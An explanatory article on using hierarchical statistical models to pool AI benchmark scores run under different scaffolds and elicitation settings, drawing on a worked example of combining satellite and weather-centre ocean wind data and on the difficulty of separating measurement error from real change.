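# Hierarchical models for pooling AI evaluations run under different scaffolds and elicitation settings

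## What an AI evaluation score mixes together

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, such as repairing a program or finding an obscure fact on the web, and reports the share it solves. That share depends partly on the model and partly on luck. It also depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks, the software that connects the model to its tools, and how much computation the model is allowed. Teams make these choices differently, so anyone who pools their results has to work out how much of the difference between two scores comes from the models. Environmental scientists face the same problem when they combine data from satellites and weather stations, which observe the same atmosphere with different instruments and different errors. They usually use a hierarchical model, which is a statistical model with one level for how observations arise and another for the process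 behind them.

Two scores from September 2026 are hard to compare because they were measured under different settings. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. The 55.8% matches the figure in Anthropic's system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks published with its release. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 in its own coding software, Claude Code, at maximum reasoning effort, fifteen times per task. OpenAI ran Astra in its research environment or through its programming interface, and its tables list the best score at any effort level.

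The 2.1-point gap could have several explanations. Astra may be the more capable model, or OpenAI's software may have suited Astra better than Claude Code suited Fable 5.1. Taking the best of several effort levels also favours whichever score happened to come out high. The gap could also be due to chance. Anthropic puts the standard error of its scores, the typical size of the chance error, at 1.6 to 2 points. If OpenAI's is similar and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the gap. The older Claude Fable 5, run in Claude Code both times, scored 42.0% in Anthropic's runs and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. These two measurements of the same model and software differ by 2.5 points, more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

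Running both models in the same software helps a little. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard for an earlier version of the benchmark, lists Astra at 87.27% and Fable 5.1 at 85.02%, both run in the program Terminus 2. The gap is nearly the same, which is some evidence that Astra really is ahead. But the tasks differ between versions, and Terminus 2 may suit Astra better.

On other benchmarks, test conditions affect scores more than the choice of model does. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collects the launch tables from that same week. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reports 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reports 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would put Sol about 20 points ahead. Marie suggests that the discrepancy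 may come from differences in the benchmark version, software, tools, budgets, scoring, or some mixture of these.

### Models, scaffolds and systems

A model is the trained AI, at a stated reasoning effort where that matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop, such as Claude Code, Terminus 2 or OpenAI's Codex CLI. A system is one model combined with one scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Terminal-Bench results by model and scaffold together, so each row describes a system.

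On the public Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% in Claude Code and 74.6% in Terminus 2. Anthropic's own figure for the model, reproduced in R&D World (2026), is 82.7%, so the three scores span about eight points. A score reported for one model can also include another model's work. R&D World notes that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same trained weights but scored 88.0% and 84.3%, because a safety filter sometimes switches Fable 5's tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through.

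An elicitation setting is any choice about how hard the evaluator tries to draw out a model's ability, including prompts, token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process), number of attempts, tools and tuning. The choice can be as small as adding an instruction, as happened with FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades software changes on correctness and on staying within the request. OpenAI gave Astra an extra message that told it, among other things, to avoid excessive test files and unrelated cleanup, and says it did not optimise the message for the test. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported its scores without one. In OpenAI's table, the two models score 64.5% and 63.6% on the extended version of the benchmark. It is unknown which would lead if both had such an instruction or neither did.

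More effort does not always raise a score. Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort and scored lower at higher effort because it made more small, unrequested changes. Fable 5 kept improving as effort increased. A table of each model's best score across effort levels may therefore compare models at different settings.

A task is one problem, a benchmark is a set of tasks, and a run is one attempt at one task. The set-up consists of the scaffold, the elicitation settings and the scoring rules.

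### Three models under two scaffolds

Here are invented scores, in per cent of tasks solved, for three models that each ran under two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| Model C | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Average | 60 | 56 | 58 |

Model A is 7 points above the overall average of 58, and scaffold 1 is 2 points above it. If the effects added up, A would score 67 under scaffold 1. It scores 70, and the extra 3 points are an interaction, an effect that depends on the combination of model and scaffold. B has the opposite pattern, so A scores higher than B under scaffold 1 but lower under scaffold 2.

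Real leaderboards contain such reversals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in Terminus 2 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.3%, but in Google's own Gemini CLI the older model scored 66.3% and the newer one 70.7%. The leaderboard gives each score a margin of 2.6 to 2.9 points. Four such margins combine to about 5.6 points if the errors are independent, so luck is a poor explanation for the 8.5-point swing, though this is the most striking of several cases on the page. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a weaker example. Its scaffold with worked examples tied for best with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and came second-worst with Claude Haiku 4.5, but the test had only fifteen tasks, each run once, and the gap between the models grew only from one task to three.

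To generalise beyond the combinations in the table, an analyst can treat the effects as random, meaning that each is a draw from a population, and estimate how widely that population varies. A source's variance component is the part of the total variation that comes from it. In the invented table, the interactions are 3, −3, −3, 3, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 36, and dividing by the two independent values among them gives an interaction variance of 18. The three model averages have a variance of 109, but each average covers only two scaffolds and so still includes half of the interaction variance. Subtracting that 9 leaves 100 for the models. The same method gives 2 for the scaffolds. Because each cell has only one score, the 18 also includes chance variation. If the scores had independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, chance would account for 4 of the 18.

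Two scaffolds are too few to learn how scaffolds vary, and larger studies can also give imprecise estimates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested several models with every combination of four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated how well a model's standing would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance.

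Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds and treated both models and scaffolds as fixed, meaning that each has its own constant effect and isn't a sample from a larger population. Starace treated only the questions as random. This suits a study of those particular scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues treat scaffolds as random because they ask about scaffolds that nobody has tried yet.

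Random effects also permit partial pooling, which estimates each group from its own data and from the other groups, weighted by how informative each is. Suppose a fourth model, D, arrives with a single score of 74 under one new scaffold. Ignoring the other models gives D an ability of 74, and ignoring D's own score gives 58. Partial pooling takes a point between them:

estimate = 58 + w × (74 − 58), where w = 100 / (100 + error variance)

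The scaffold and interaction components make the error variance 20, so w is 0.83 and the estimate is about 71. If D had attempted only 25 tasks, chance would add roughly 77 to the error variance. The estimate would then fall to about 66, closer to the average, because a noisier score gets less weight.

Pulling D towards 58 is reasonable only if D is exchangeable with A, B and C, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes it from them. If D is a year newer, 58 is the wrong value to pull it towards, and the analyst has to include the effect of release date in the statistical model.

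### Data, process, parameters

All of this fits a general form. Cressie and Moores (2021), in *Spatial Statistics*, write Z for the data, Y for the process and θ for the parameters. With p for probability and a vertical bar for "given", and with the set of locations known in advance, their hierarchical model is

p(Z, Y, θ) = p(Z | Y, θ) × p(Y | θ) × p(θ)

The first factor, the measurement level, describes how observations arise if the process and parameters are known. In the example of Australian temperatures in January 2009, it covers the weather stations' errors. The second, the process level, describes how temperature varies across the continent. The third expresses uncertainty about the parameters θ, such as how large the station errors are. Analysts then use Bayes' rule to infer the process from the data. Some skip the third factor and use a single best estimate of θ, which is simpler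 but leaves out the uncertainty about θ.

Cressie and Moores consider the hierarchical form appropriate throughout applied statistics. For AI evaluations, the data are passes and failures on tasks, the process is each model's ability, and the parameters include the variance components. Hardy and colleagues add up effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and their pairings, then convert the sum into a probability of success, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

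The simplest version of the measurement level assumes that errors are independent once the process is known, and this assumption can be wrong. If a scaffold has a fault that neither level includes, every score from that scaffold is off in the same direction, but the calculation still treats those scores as independent observations.

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) similarly complain that most AI evaluations treat a score as a true score plus random error that averaging removes. They add terms for the phrasing of the question, for settings such as sampling temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and for context such as the system prompt. These factors shift scores systematically, so averaging many runs under one set-up doesn't remove the shifts. An evaluator can recover ability only if the shifts average out over the range of conditions that matter, but most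 benchmarks supply only one phrasing per question.

Likewise, if every model has run only in its maker's scaffold, a model's ability is not identifiable, meaning that no number of such runs can separate its effect on the score from the scaffold's. A hierarchical model will still produce an estimate, but the split between ability and scaffold effect comes from the assumptions in the likelihood p(Y | θ) and the prior p(θ).

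### What counts as error

Whether a scaffold effect counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the earlier invented example, the variance was 100 for models, 2 for scaffolds and 18 for the interaction. Someone choosing a system to deploy should count all 120 as real variation. Model A under scaffold 1 has the highest score in the table, 70, and they have no reason to care how much of that comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

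Only the variance of 100 is useful for ranking models. If two models run under different scaffolds, the error in the difference between their scores has a variance of 40, twice the sum of 2 and 18. Running both under one shared scaffold cancels the scaffold effect but only lowers it to 36, because most of the error comes from scaffolds favouring particular models. Testing both under the same four scaffolds cuts the variance to 9.

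Hardy and colleagues use the term "object of measurement" for the thing whose differences the evaluator wants to detect. In their data, systems can be ranked far more reliably than models can.

Whether to treat randomness between runs as noise also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator estimating average ability can treat it as noise and reduce it with more runs, but for a customer it may be the main thing to know about the product. A system that always solves the same half of the tasks and a system that solves every task half the time both score 50% on average, but only the second benefits from another try.

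OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a software reverse-engineering test, help distinguish these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Most of Sol's failures are therefore on tasks it fails repeatedly. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. A given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty in the score comes from the choice of tasks, and extra runs would reduce it little.

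From here on, unqualified "ability" means a model's ability averaged over scaffolds like those in the data. Scaffold effects and interactions then count as error at the measurement level. When the object of measurement is a system rather than a model, they belong to the process level. Run-to-run variation stays at the measurement level unless consistency is the quantity of interest.

People who rely on pooled scores do not all need to measure the same thing. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, and Starace points out that when each team tests its model in its own best scaffold, the forecast contains a hidden mix of model and scaffold effects. If scaffolds improved along with models, the trend may still be a fair guide to future systems, but it overstates how much the models improved. Regulators see the scores in system cards and policy discussions, and to write rules that apply to models,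 they need scores that do not depend on whose scaffold was used.

Laboratories compare evaluation results with safety thresholds. OpenAI, for example, judged that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and ran several of its tests without the safeguards that customers get. An average over ordinary scaffolds is too low for this comparison, because the danger depends on what the model could do for someone who has built a better scaffold. Any elicitation shortfall, the gap between what a model does in a given set-up and what it could do, makes the model look safer than it is.

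## Estimating an ocean wind field from two instruments

Winds at the sea surface drive ocean currents and affect how much heat and moisture pass between the ocean and the atmosphere. In the 1990s, researchers studying these effects in the tropics lacked wind maps that were both complete and detailed. Satellites measured the wind in detail but only along strips of ocean, while maps from weather centres had full coverage but blurred the smaller features. *Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* (Wikle, Milliff and colleagues, 2001) combined both sources in a hierarchical model to estimate the wind over the western tropical Pacific every six hours for two weeks in 1996.

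The satellite carried NSCAT, a NASA radar that sent pulses down to the sea. Small ripples scattered the pulses back, and a formula converted the echo into a wind speed and direction 10 metres above the surface. Each reading covered a cell about 50 km across. Because the satellite orbited over the poles, it crossed only a small part of the tropics in any six hours.

The second source was the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). Its staff feed the few available readings from ships and buoys into a global forecasting program, which estimates the wind everywhere else. The result, which meteorologists call an analysis, has a value every six hours at points about 200 km apart. Like the first source, which infers wind from ripples, the analysis is an estimate rather than a direct record of the wind.

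Wikle and colleagues wanted to estimate the wind on a third scale, a grid with points one degree (roughly 110 km) apart. The grid has 3,072 points and the study period has 54 six-hour steps, which makes about 166,000 combinations of place and time. They had about 200,000 observations, but these were spread very unevenly.

### Berliner's three levels

The division into data, process and parameters comes from the statistician Mark Berliner, who directed the Geophysical Statistics Project at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. His *Hierarchical Bayesian Time Series Models* (1996) set out a general hierarchical model for data that arrive over time. Forecasters already used the data and process levels. The parameter level was new, as *A Bayesian tutorial for data assimilation* (Wikle and Berliner, 2006) explains.

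Wikle, Milliff and colleagues (2013), in *Modern Statistical Methods in Oceanography*, call the idea simple but revolutionary, because it gave scientists a consistent way to divide the uncertainty in a complicated system. The timing also helped, since statisticians were then adopting simulation methods that could fit such models, which are usually too complicated to solve with a formula.

An early application, a 1998 model of winds over the Labrador Sea, used a simple balance between air pressure and wind at its process level. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Analysis of Massive Data Streams* (2004), the tropical wind model extended this method and grew out of Wikle's postdoctoral work. Berliner was one of the tropical model's four authors.

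Noel Cressie and Wikle later stated the approach in general form in a 2011 textbook. For a process that changes over time, it has two equations:

Z_t = H(Y_t, θ_d, ε_t)

Y_t = M(Y_{t−1}, θ_p, η_t)

Y and Z are again the process and the data, here at time t. The function H converts the true state into what the instruments would record, with error ε_t. The function M advances the state one time step, with error η_t because no set of equations predicts the atmosphere perfectly. The parameters θ_d and θ_p belong to the measurement and process levels, respectively, and their prior distributions complete the model.

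The approach is now common beyond oceanography. *A Systematic Review of Spatio-Temporal Statistical Models* (Habereder, Kneib and colleagues, 2025) examined 83 applied papers published since 2021, mostly in fields such as epidemiology and ecology, and found that hierarchical models were the type used most often.

### Pooling at one location

The simplest case is a single place at a single time. Suppose the process level predicts a wind of 8 m/s with a variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 m/s. Instrument A reads 10 m/s with an error variance of 1, and instrument B reads 7 m/s with an error variance of 4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, Bayes' rule weights each value by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance.

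| | Wind (m/s) | Variance | Precision | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process prior | 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Instrument A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Instrument B | 7 | 4 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| Pooled | 9.17 | 0.67 | 1.5 | |

The pooled estimate is

(0.25 × 8 + 1 × 10 + 0.25 × 7) / 1.5 = 13.75 / 1.5 = 9.17 m/s

and its variance is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. This is the same rule as partial pooling, with the process prior in the role of the overall average.

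Instrument B is worth including even though it is much less precise than A. Without it, the estimate would be 9.6 with a variance of 0.8. Adding a source with independent errors always reduces the variance, provided the analyst uses the correct error variance for that source.

The pooled variance depends on the precisions and not on the readings. If B had read 1 m/s, the estimate would fall to 8.17 but its variance would still be 0.67. The readings would then differ by 9 m/s, about four times the typical difference between the two instruments. Most people would suspect a fault, but the calculation does not flag one. A model that estimates the error variances from many readings can adjust those estimates when the instruments disagree this much, but only as far as its priors on the variances allow.

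### Borrowing from neighbouring places

Most grid points had no satellite reading at a given time, so the estimate there must use readings from elsewhere. Wikle and Berliner illustrate this with three places. The prior mean is 18 at each, with a variance of 1. An instrument with an error variance of 0.5 reads 16 at the second place and 23 at the third, and the first has no reading.

If the first place has a prior correlation of 0.61 with the second and 0.22 with the third, its estimate moves from 18 to 17.48 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75. The low reading at the second place lowers the estimate, and the high reading at the third has little effect because the correlation is weaker. If the three places are uncorrelated, the readings change neither the estimate nor the variance at the first place.

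The wind model does the same thing for thousands of points and across time as well as space. Its process level determines the correlations, so the modelers don't have to specify each one by hand.

### A measurement equation for each source

Wikle and colleagues gave each source its own equation, and both equations contain the same true wind:

satellite reading = wind at the nearest grid point + error

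NCEP value = weighted average of the wind at the nine nearest grid points + error

These equations account for the difference in resolution. An NCEP value is too smooth to represent the wind at one point, so the second equation treats it as a weighted average of the true wind over the surrounding area. The weights fall linearly with distance and reach zero at 165 km, so a grid point 55 km away counts twice as much as one 110 km away. A smooth NCEP map is therefore compatible with strong local variation in the true wind. Without the averaging, the smoothness would count as evidence that the true wind varies little locally.

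Each source also has its own error variance. For the satellite, an earlier validation study compared NSCAT readings with ocean buoy measurements and found a typical error of 1.3 m/s in each wind component, a variance of about 1.7. Wikle and colleagues raised this to 2.0 because assigning each reading to the nearest grid point and six-hour step adds some error.

They found little in the literature about the size of NCEP's errors, so they assumed a variance of 1.7 in the interior of the map and 3.4 at the edges, where fewer grid points were available for the averaging. Because they were unsure of these variances, they gave them wider priors than the satellite's error variances. The resulting winds were not very sensitive to the choice.

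The measurement level also assumes, as is usual, that errors are independent. This is plausible between the two sources, since NCEP did not use the satellite data. It is harder to defend within the NCEP map, and Wikle and colleagues call it their least tenable assumption. A forecasting program that puts a storm in the wrong place will get many neighbouring values wrong together, so the model gives the NCEP map too much weight. The team believed this had little effect on the results, but the sensitivity checks they describe varied the size of the errors, not the correlation between them.

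### A process equation built from physics

At the process level, the wind at each time is a sum of three parts:

Y_t = μ + Φa_t + Ψb_t

The first part, μ, is the average wind, with separate values for land and sea. The second describes large waves that travel along the equator. The third describes small features such as the bands of wind inside a storm. Φ and Ψ are fixed sets of spatial patterns, and the coefficients a_t and b_t give the strength of each pattern at time t. Wikle and colleagues used this form separately for the east–west and north–south winds.

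The large waves come from fluid dynamics. The atmosphere is much thinner than it is wide, so physicists can approximate it as a shallow layer of fluid on a rotating planet. The equations for such a layer have wave-like solutions near the equator, and researchers have observed these waves. Wikle and colleagues kept eight of them, which describe most of the large-scale motion with 16 coefficients at each time.

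The coefficients then change from one six-hour step to the next:

a_t = H_a a_{t−1} + noise

b_t = H_b b_{t−1} + noise

The theory also suggests a value of H_a for the large waves. Each wave has two coefficients, and H_a rotates the pair by an angle that depends on the wave's frequency. One of the eight waves completes about 0.67 cycles a day, so the prior mean for its rotation is about 60 degrees every six hours. Real winds do not follow perfect waves, so the model adds noise at each step and puts a wide prior on H_a, which allows the data to shift the estimate away from the theoretical value.

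Theory is less helpful for the small features. The team expected them to persist somewhat, so they set the prior mean for H_b so that 40% of a feature's strength carries over to the next step. At that rate, less than 3% remains after a day, but a satellite pass can still improve the estimates for a few hours before and after it.

These two equations also determine how a reading from one place and time affects estimates for others. A reading changes the estimated coefficients, and each coefficient affects the estimated wind wherever its pattern extends. A reading therefore affects estimates across the whole region through the large waves, but only nearby estimates through the small features.

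Good enough data can override a model's prior assumptions. The prior here treats the east–west and north–south winds as independent, but the final estimates for the two have an average correlation of 0.3. Storms produce such correlations.

### The prior that mattered most

The third level has priors for the error variances, for H_a and H_b, and for the size of the noise at each step. Wikle and colleagues reran the analysis with different values for one parameter at a time and found that most of these priors made little difference. The model was too large for them to test combinations of changes.

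The exception was the prior on the noise in the small features, which controls how much fine detail the wind has. Earlier studies had found that, at scales from 1 km to 1,000 km, the energy in tropical winds is proportional to 1/k^(5/3), where k is the number of waves per unit of distance. Halving the size of a feature therefore cuts its energy by a factor of about 3.2. The same exponent appears in Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory of turbulence.

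The team set narrow priors around the values this law implies. With wider priors, the estimated winds no longer followed the law at every scale, because the satellite had missed large areas and the NCEP map contains little fine detail. In those areas, the amount of small-scale variation comes mainly from the prior, which can make the wind realistically rough but can't locate a particular gust.

Wikle and colleagues fitted the model with a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each group of unknowns given the current values of the others. They ran it for 2,400 rounds and discarded the first 800. Each of the remaining 1,600 rounds provides one complete history of the wind that is consistent with the data and the physics. The average of these histories is the best estimate, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

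### What the combined estimate gained

The clearest test involved Tropical Cyclone Dale, which was crossing the region on 7 November 1996. Where surface winds converge, or flow together, air rises, and moist rising air forms clouds, so bands of converging wind should lie under bands of high, cold cloud. The NCEP map was too coarse to contain the storm's banded structure, and its converging winds did not line up with the clouds. In the combined estimate, the converging winds spiralled into the centre of the cyclone and closely matched the cloud bands in an image from a Japanese weather satellite.

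This is good evidence because the team did not use the cloud image to fit the model, but it is limited because the comparison was visual and covered one storm. In a second, less informative test, the team left out more than 5,000 satellite readings from the same period, refitted the model and compared its estimates with the missing readings. The relationship was still roughly linear. But Wikle and colleagues report no average error and no comparison with the NCEP map alone, so it is hard to tell how much the satellite passes at other times helped.

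The uncertainty of the combined estimate also varies sensibly from place to place. For Cyclone Dale, the uncertainty in how fast the winds converged was lowest along the satellite's track and higher in the gaps.

Ocean forecasters have since used this kind of output. In their 2013 review, Wikle and colleagues describe a similar wind model for the Mediterranean, where an operational system issues ten-day forecasts of upper-ocean conditions. Researchers took ten wind histories from the model and ran the ocean forecast with each. The resulting sea levels differed mainly in a few places where the wind set off instabilities in the water. Forecasters could therefore see where errors in the wind mattered, which they could not have learned from a single best map of the wind.

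### Why pooling works for wind

Pooling works here partly because the wind at a given place and time is a physical quantity that exists whether or not an instrument measures it. This justifies using the same Y in both measurement equations. Still, nobody observes the wind on the one-degree grid, and the team had to choose that scale and work out how each source relates to it. For AI evaluations, it is less clear that scores from different scaffolds reflect a common quantity.

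The method also depends on nearby places and times resembling each other. Cressie and Moores trace this principle to the geographer Waldo Tobler, whose First Law of Geography holds that near things are more related than distant ones. Because of this resemblance, a strip of satellite readings can improve the estimate for the gap beside it. Analysts also know the distances in kilometres and hours before they look at the data, so they can predict which readings will be relevant to which gaps.

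Another advantage was that researchers had checked the satellite against independent buoy readings, which gave its error variance from outside the model. If instrument A in the earlier example really had an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the right estimate would be 8.33 with a variance of 1.33. An analyst who used the wrong figure would report 9.17 and half the true variance, and couldn't detect the mistake from the three numbers being pooled. Without outside calibration, an analyst may be unable to separate measurement error from real change.

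NCEP lacked a calibration of this kind, and buoys would have been a poor way to get one because NCEP uses buoy readings to make its maps. The wind model was still usable because the other source's error was known and the results changed little under other reasonable values for NCEP's error. The model probably would not have been usable if neither error had been known.

Finally, the team used physics and earlier observations to constrain the process before they looked at their two weeks of data. The wave patterns came from fluid dynamics, their frequencies from earlier observations, and the 5/3 law from several separate studies of wind. The prior for the average wind came from four months of NCEP maps that excluded the study period. The model could therefore fill gaps in the data with structure that other evidence supported, which two weeks of strips and blurred maps would not have been enough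 to discover.

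## When data cannot separate measurement error from real change

The wind model could separate instrument error from real variation in the wind largely because buoys had already shown how big the satellite's errors were. Wikle and colleagues recommend modelling the process directly partly because it helps to separate measurement uncertainty from variation in the process. But without a check like the buoys, the data may not be enough to estimate both, even when the model has a separate level for each.

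Suppose the true temperatures of many lakes have variance Q, and someone takes one reading at each lake with error variance R. The readings then have variance Q + R. If that total is 5, Q = 4 and R = 1 fit the data as well as Q = 1 and R = 4, and reading more lakes would only make the estimate of the total more precise. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) warns against statistical models of this kind, in which two variances appear only as a sum. The split matters because it changes the estimate for each lake. If a lake reads 3 degrees above average, partial pooling puts its true temperature 2.4 degrees above average when Q = 4 and R = 1, but only 0.6 degrees above when Q = 1 and R = 4.

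### A random walk observed with noise

Readings over time can do better, because real change accumulates and measurement error does not. The standard example is a random walk, a quantity that moves by a random step in each period:

Y_t = Y_{t−1} + η_t, where the step η_t has variance Q

Z_t = Y_t + ε_t, where the measurement error ε_t has variance R

All the steps and errors are independent, and the analyst sees only the readings Z. Subtracting each reading from the next gives

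D_t = Z_t − Z_{t−1} = η_t + ε_t − ε_{t−1}

The three terms are independent, so their variances add up:

Var(D_t) = Q + 2R

The next difference is D_{t+1} = η_{t+1} + ε_{t+1} − ε_t. The only term it has in common with D_t is ε_t, which enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. Therefore

Cov(D_t, D_{t+1}) = −R

A reading that is too high makes the change before it look too large and the change after it too small, so measurement error gives neighbouring differences a negative covariance. Real steps do not produce this pattern. If R is the variance of the measurement error and Q is the variance of the real steps, the differences have variance Q + 2R and neighbouring differences have covariance −R, so both R and Q are identifiable. If the variance is 3 and the covariance is −1, then R is 1 and Q is 3 − 2 = 1.

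With few readings, an analyst can get both R and Q badly wrong. By the usual large-sample formula, 20 differences from this random walk give a typical error of about 0.8 in R and 1.0 in Q, which is as large as Q itself. With 100 differences, the errors are still about 0.35 and 0.5. Sometimes the sample covariance is positive, which implies a negative R. Since a variance cannot be negative, software will usually report R as zero, as if the readings had no measurement error.

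Fitting the whole series at once is more precise because it also uses changes over longer gaps. A change over m periods has variance mQ + 2R, so the part from real change (mQ) grows with the gap while the part from measurement error (2R) stays the same. But if Q is small, only long gaps help much in estimating it, and a short series contains few of them.

The derivation also assumes that the steps are independent of the errors. Barraquand and Gibaud (2025), in *Identifiability of linear stochastic state-space models with application to ecology*, give the example of bad weather, which can both slow the growth of an animal population and make the animals harder to see. If η_t and ε_t have covariance C, the variance of the differences becomes Q + 2R + 2C and the covariance becomes −(R + C). The data still determine Q, but R = 1 with C = 0 gives the same variance and covariance as R = 0.5 with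 C = 0.5. For a process that fluctuates around a fixed average, Barraquand and Gibaud show that Q cannot be recovered either when there is such a covariance. A laboratory that improves its scaffold whenever it releases a better model creates a similar correlation between real change and measurement error.

### How often the separation fails

Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models’ dirty little secrets*, measured how often the separation fails when the analyst has the right equations and the errors really are independent. They simulated a process that keeps a fraction ρ of its previous value at each step:

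Y_t = ρY_{t−1} + η_t, with ρ = 0.7

The measurement error always had a standard deviation of 0.1. The process noise took seven values between 0.01 and 1, so the measurement error ranged from ten times the process noise to a tenth of it. For each value, the team generated 200 series of 100 readings. They estimated ρ, the two standard deviations and the hidden values Y, and compared the results with those from using the true parameters.

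In 29.6% of the series, the error in the estimated hidden values was more than 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. Most of the problems occurred when the measurement error was larger than the process noise, which is when ecologists most need a hierarchical model. The fit often estimated the measurement error to be close to zero, so the estimated process followed the noisy readings.

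In the worst case, the measurement error is ten times the process noise, so the process contributes about 2% of the variance of the readings, and neighbouring readings have a correlation of about 0.013. Such a small correlation is hard to detect because chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in a series of 100 readings and about 0.045 in a series of 500. Auger-Méthé and colleagues also tried 500 readings and found fewer failures, but many remained when the measurement error was at least five times the process noise. The random walk, which has ρ fixed at 1, also did better, though some estimates of the process noise still fell to zero when the measurement error was ten times as large.

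Barraquand and Gibaud later showed that the two variances in this simulation are identifiable in theory. The failures therefore come from having too little data, and a long enough series would prevent them. Few ecologists have a series that long, since bird counts often cover about 50 years at most.

Bayesian fitting made the problem harder to notice. With vague priors, many of the estimates were still far from the truth, but the estimated measurement error no longer fell to zero, and only 37 of the 1,400 fits failed the usual convergence check.

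The team had first met the problem in data on 15 polar bears. A bear on sea ice moves both by walking and by drifting with the ice, and the team wanted to isolate the walking to gauge how much energy each bear used. The bears' GPS collars were accurate to within 30 metres, but the estimates of ice drift had large errors. For three bears, the fitted model put the drift error close to zero in at least one direction. These bears had used the same area of ice as the others, so their drift data were unlikely to be more accurate. The model had probably counted drift errors as walking, and the three bears' estimated walking distances were towards the top of the range.

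### Fine-scale variation in maps

The same problem arises in mapping, with distance in place of time. A geostatistician usually describes a property such as soil temperature as a smooth pattern plus leftover variation that even close neighbours do not share. The variance of the leftover part is called the nugget. Tang, Zhang and Banerjee (2019), in *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models*, proved that increasingly dense readings in a fixed region determine the size of the nugget. But the readings cannot show how much of it comes from instrument noise and how much from real variation in the ground over distances shorter than the gaps between readings.

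Suppose the smooth pattern is known exactly and gives 16°C at some spot. The thermometer there reads 20°C, and the nugget is 4.

| | All real variation | Half and half | All instrument error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate at the spot (°C) | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Variance of the true temperature at a new spot nearby | 4 | 2 | 0 |

*From Kriging to Spatial AI* (2026) explains that a map should be smoother than the readings if the nugget is measurement error, but predictions for new places should include the nugget if it is real variation. According to *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021), much of the earlier mapping software predicted instrument readings rather than true values, so users could mistake the uncertainty of a reading for the uncertainty of the process.

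Researchers in different fields interpret the nugget differently. *Spatial Variation in Soil Properties among North American Ecosystems* attributes the nugget, which averages 44% of the variation in soil moisture, to real variation over less than a metre. *Impact of Data Processing and Antenna Frequency on Spatial Structure Modelling*, a study of ground-penetrating radar, treats the nugget as measurement error and uses it to judge methods of cleaning the signal. Both interpretations may be reasonable for the instruments used, but the size of the nugget can't confirm either.

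The nugget also depends on the sampling method. *Combining two national‐scale datasets to map soil properties* compares two surveys of magnesium in the soils of England and Wales. On a logarithmic scale, the nugget is 0.316 in the first survey and 0.153 in the second. The researchers attribute the difference to the second survey averaging each sample over a larger area, which smooths out local variation.

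A second reading at the same spot can separate instrument error from real variation. Two readings of one true temperature differ only through instrument error, so their difference has variance 2R. In the example, they would typically differ by 2.8 degrees if the whole nugget were instrument error and would agree exactly if it were all real variation. The documentation for ArcGIS Desktop, a mapping program, lists repeat readings as one option. Users without them have to enter a known error variance or choose the split themselves.

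However, repeat readings reveal only the errors that differ between them. Zammit-Mangion and Cressie (2017), in *FRK*, describe mapping software that allows for a systematic error common to every reading in a small cell of the map. Taking more readings in the cell does not separate this error from real variation between cells. The software requires the user to set either the error or the variation to zero, and the choice considerably affects the predictions.

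### Replicates, calibration and priors

Replicates also help when the quantity changes over time. In the random walk above, 20 differences from 21 readings estimated R with a typical error of 0.8. If a team takes two independent readings in each of the 21 periods, the differences within pairs estimate R directly, with a typical error of about 0.3. Spreading the same 42 readings over a series twice as long, with one reading per period, would reduce the error only to about 0.5.

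*A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* recommends replicates over longer series for separating measurement error from real change. It mentions a proposal that wildlife managers count a population twice every second year instead of once a year. It also notes that many surveys already contain replicates, which teams lose by adding up counts from separate stretches of ground. Two counts on the same foggy day are poor replicates because the fog affects both. On a leaderboard, the nearest equivalent to replication is running each model under more than one scaffold.

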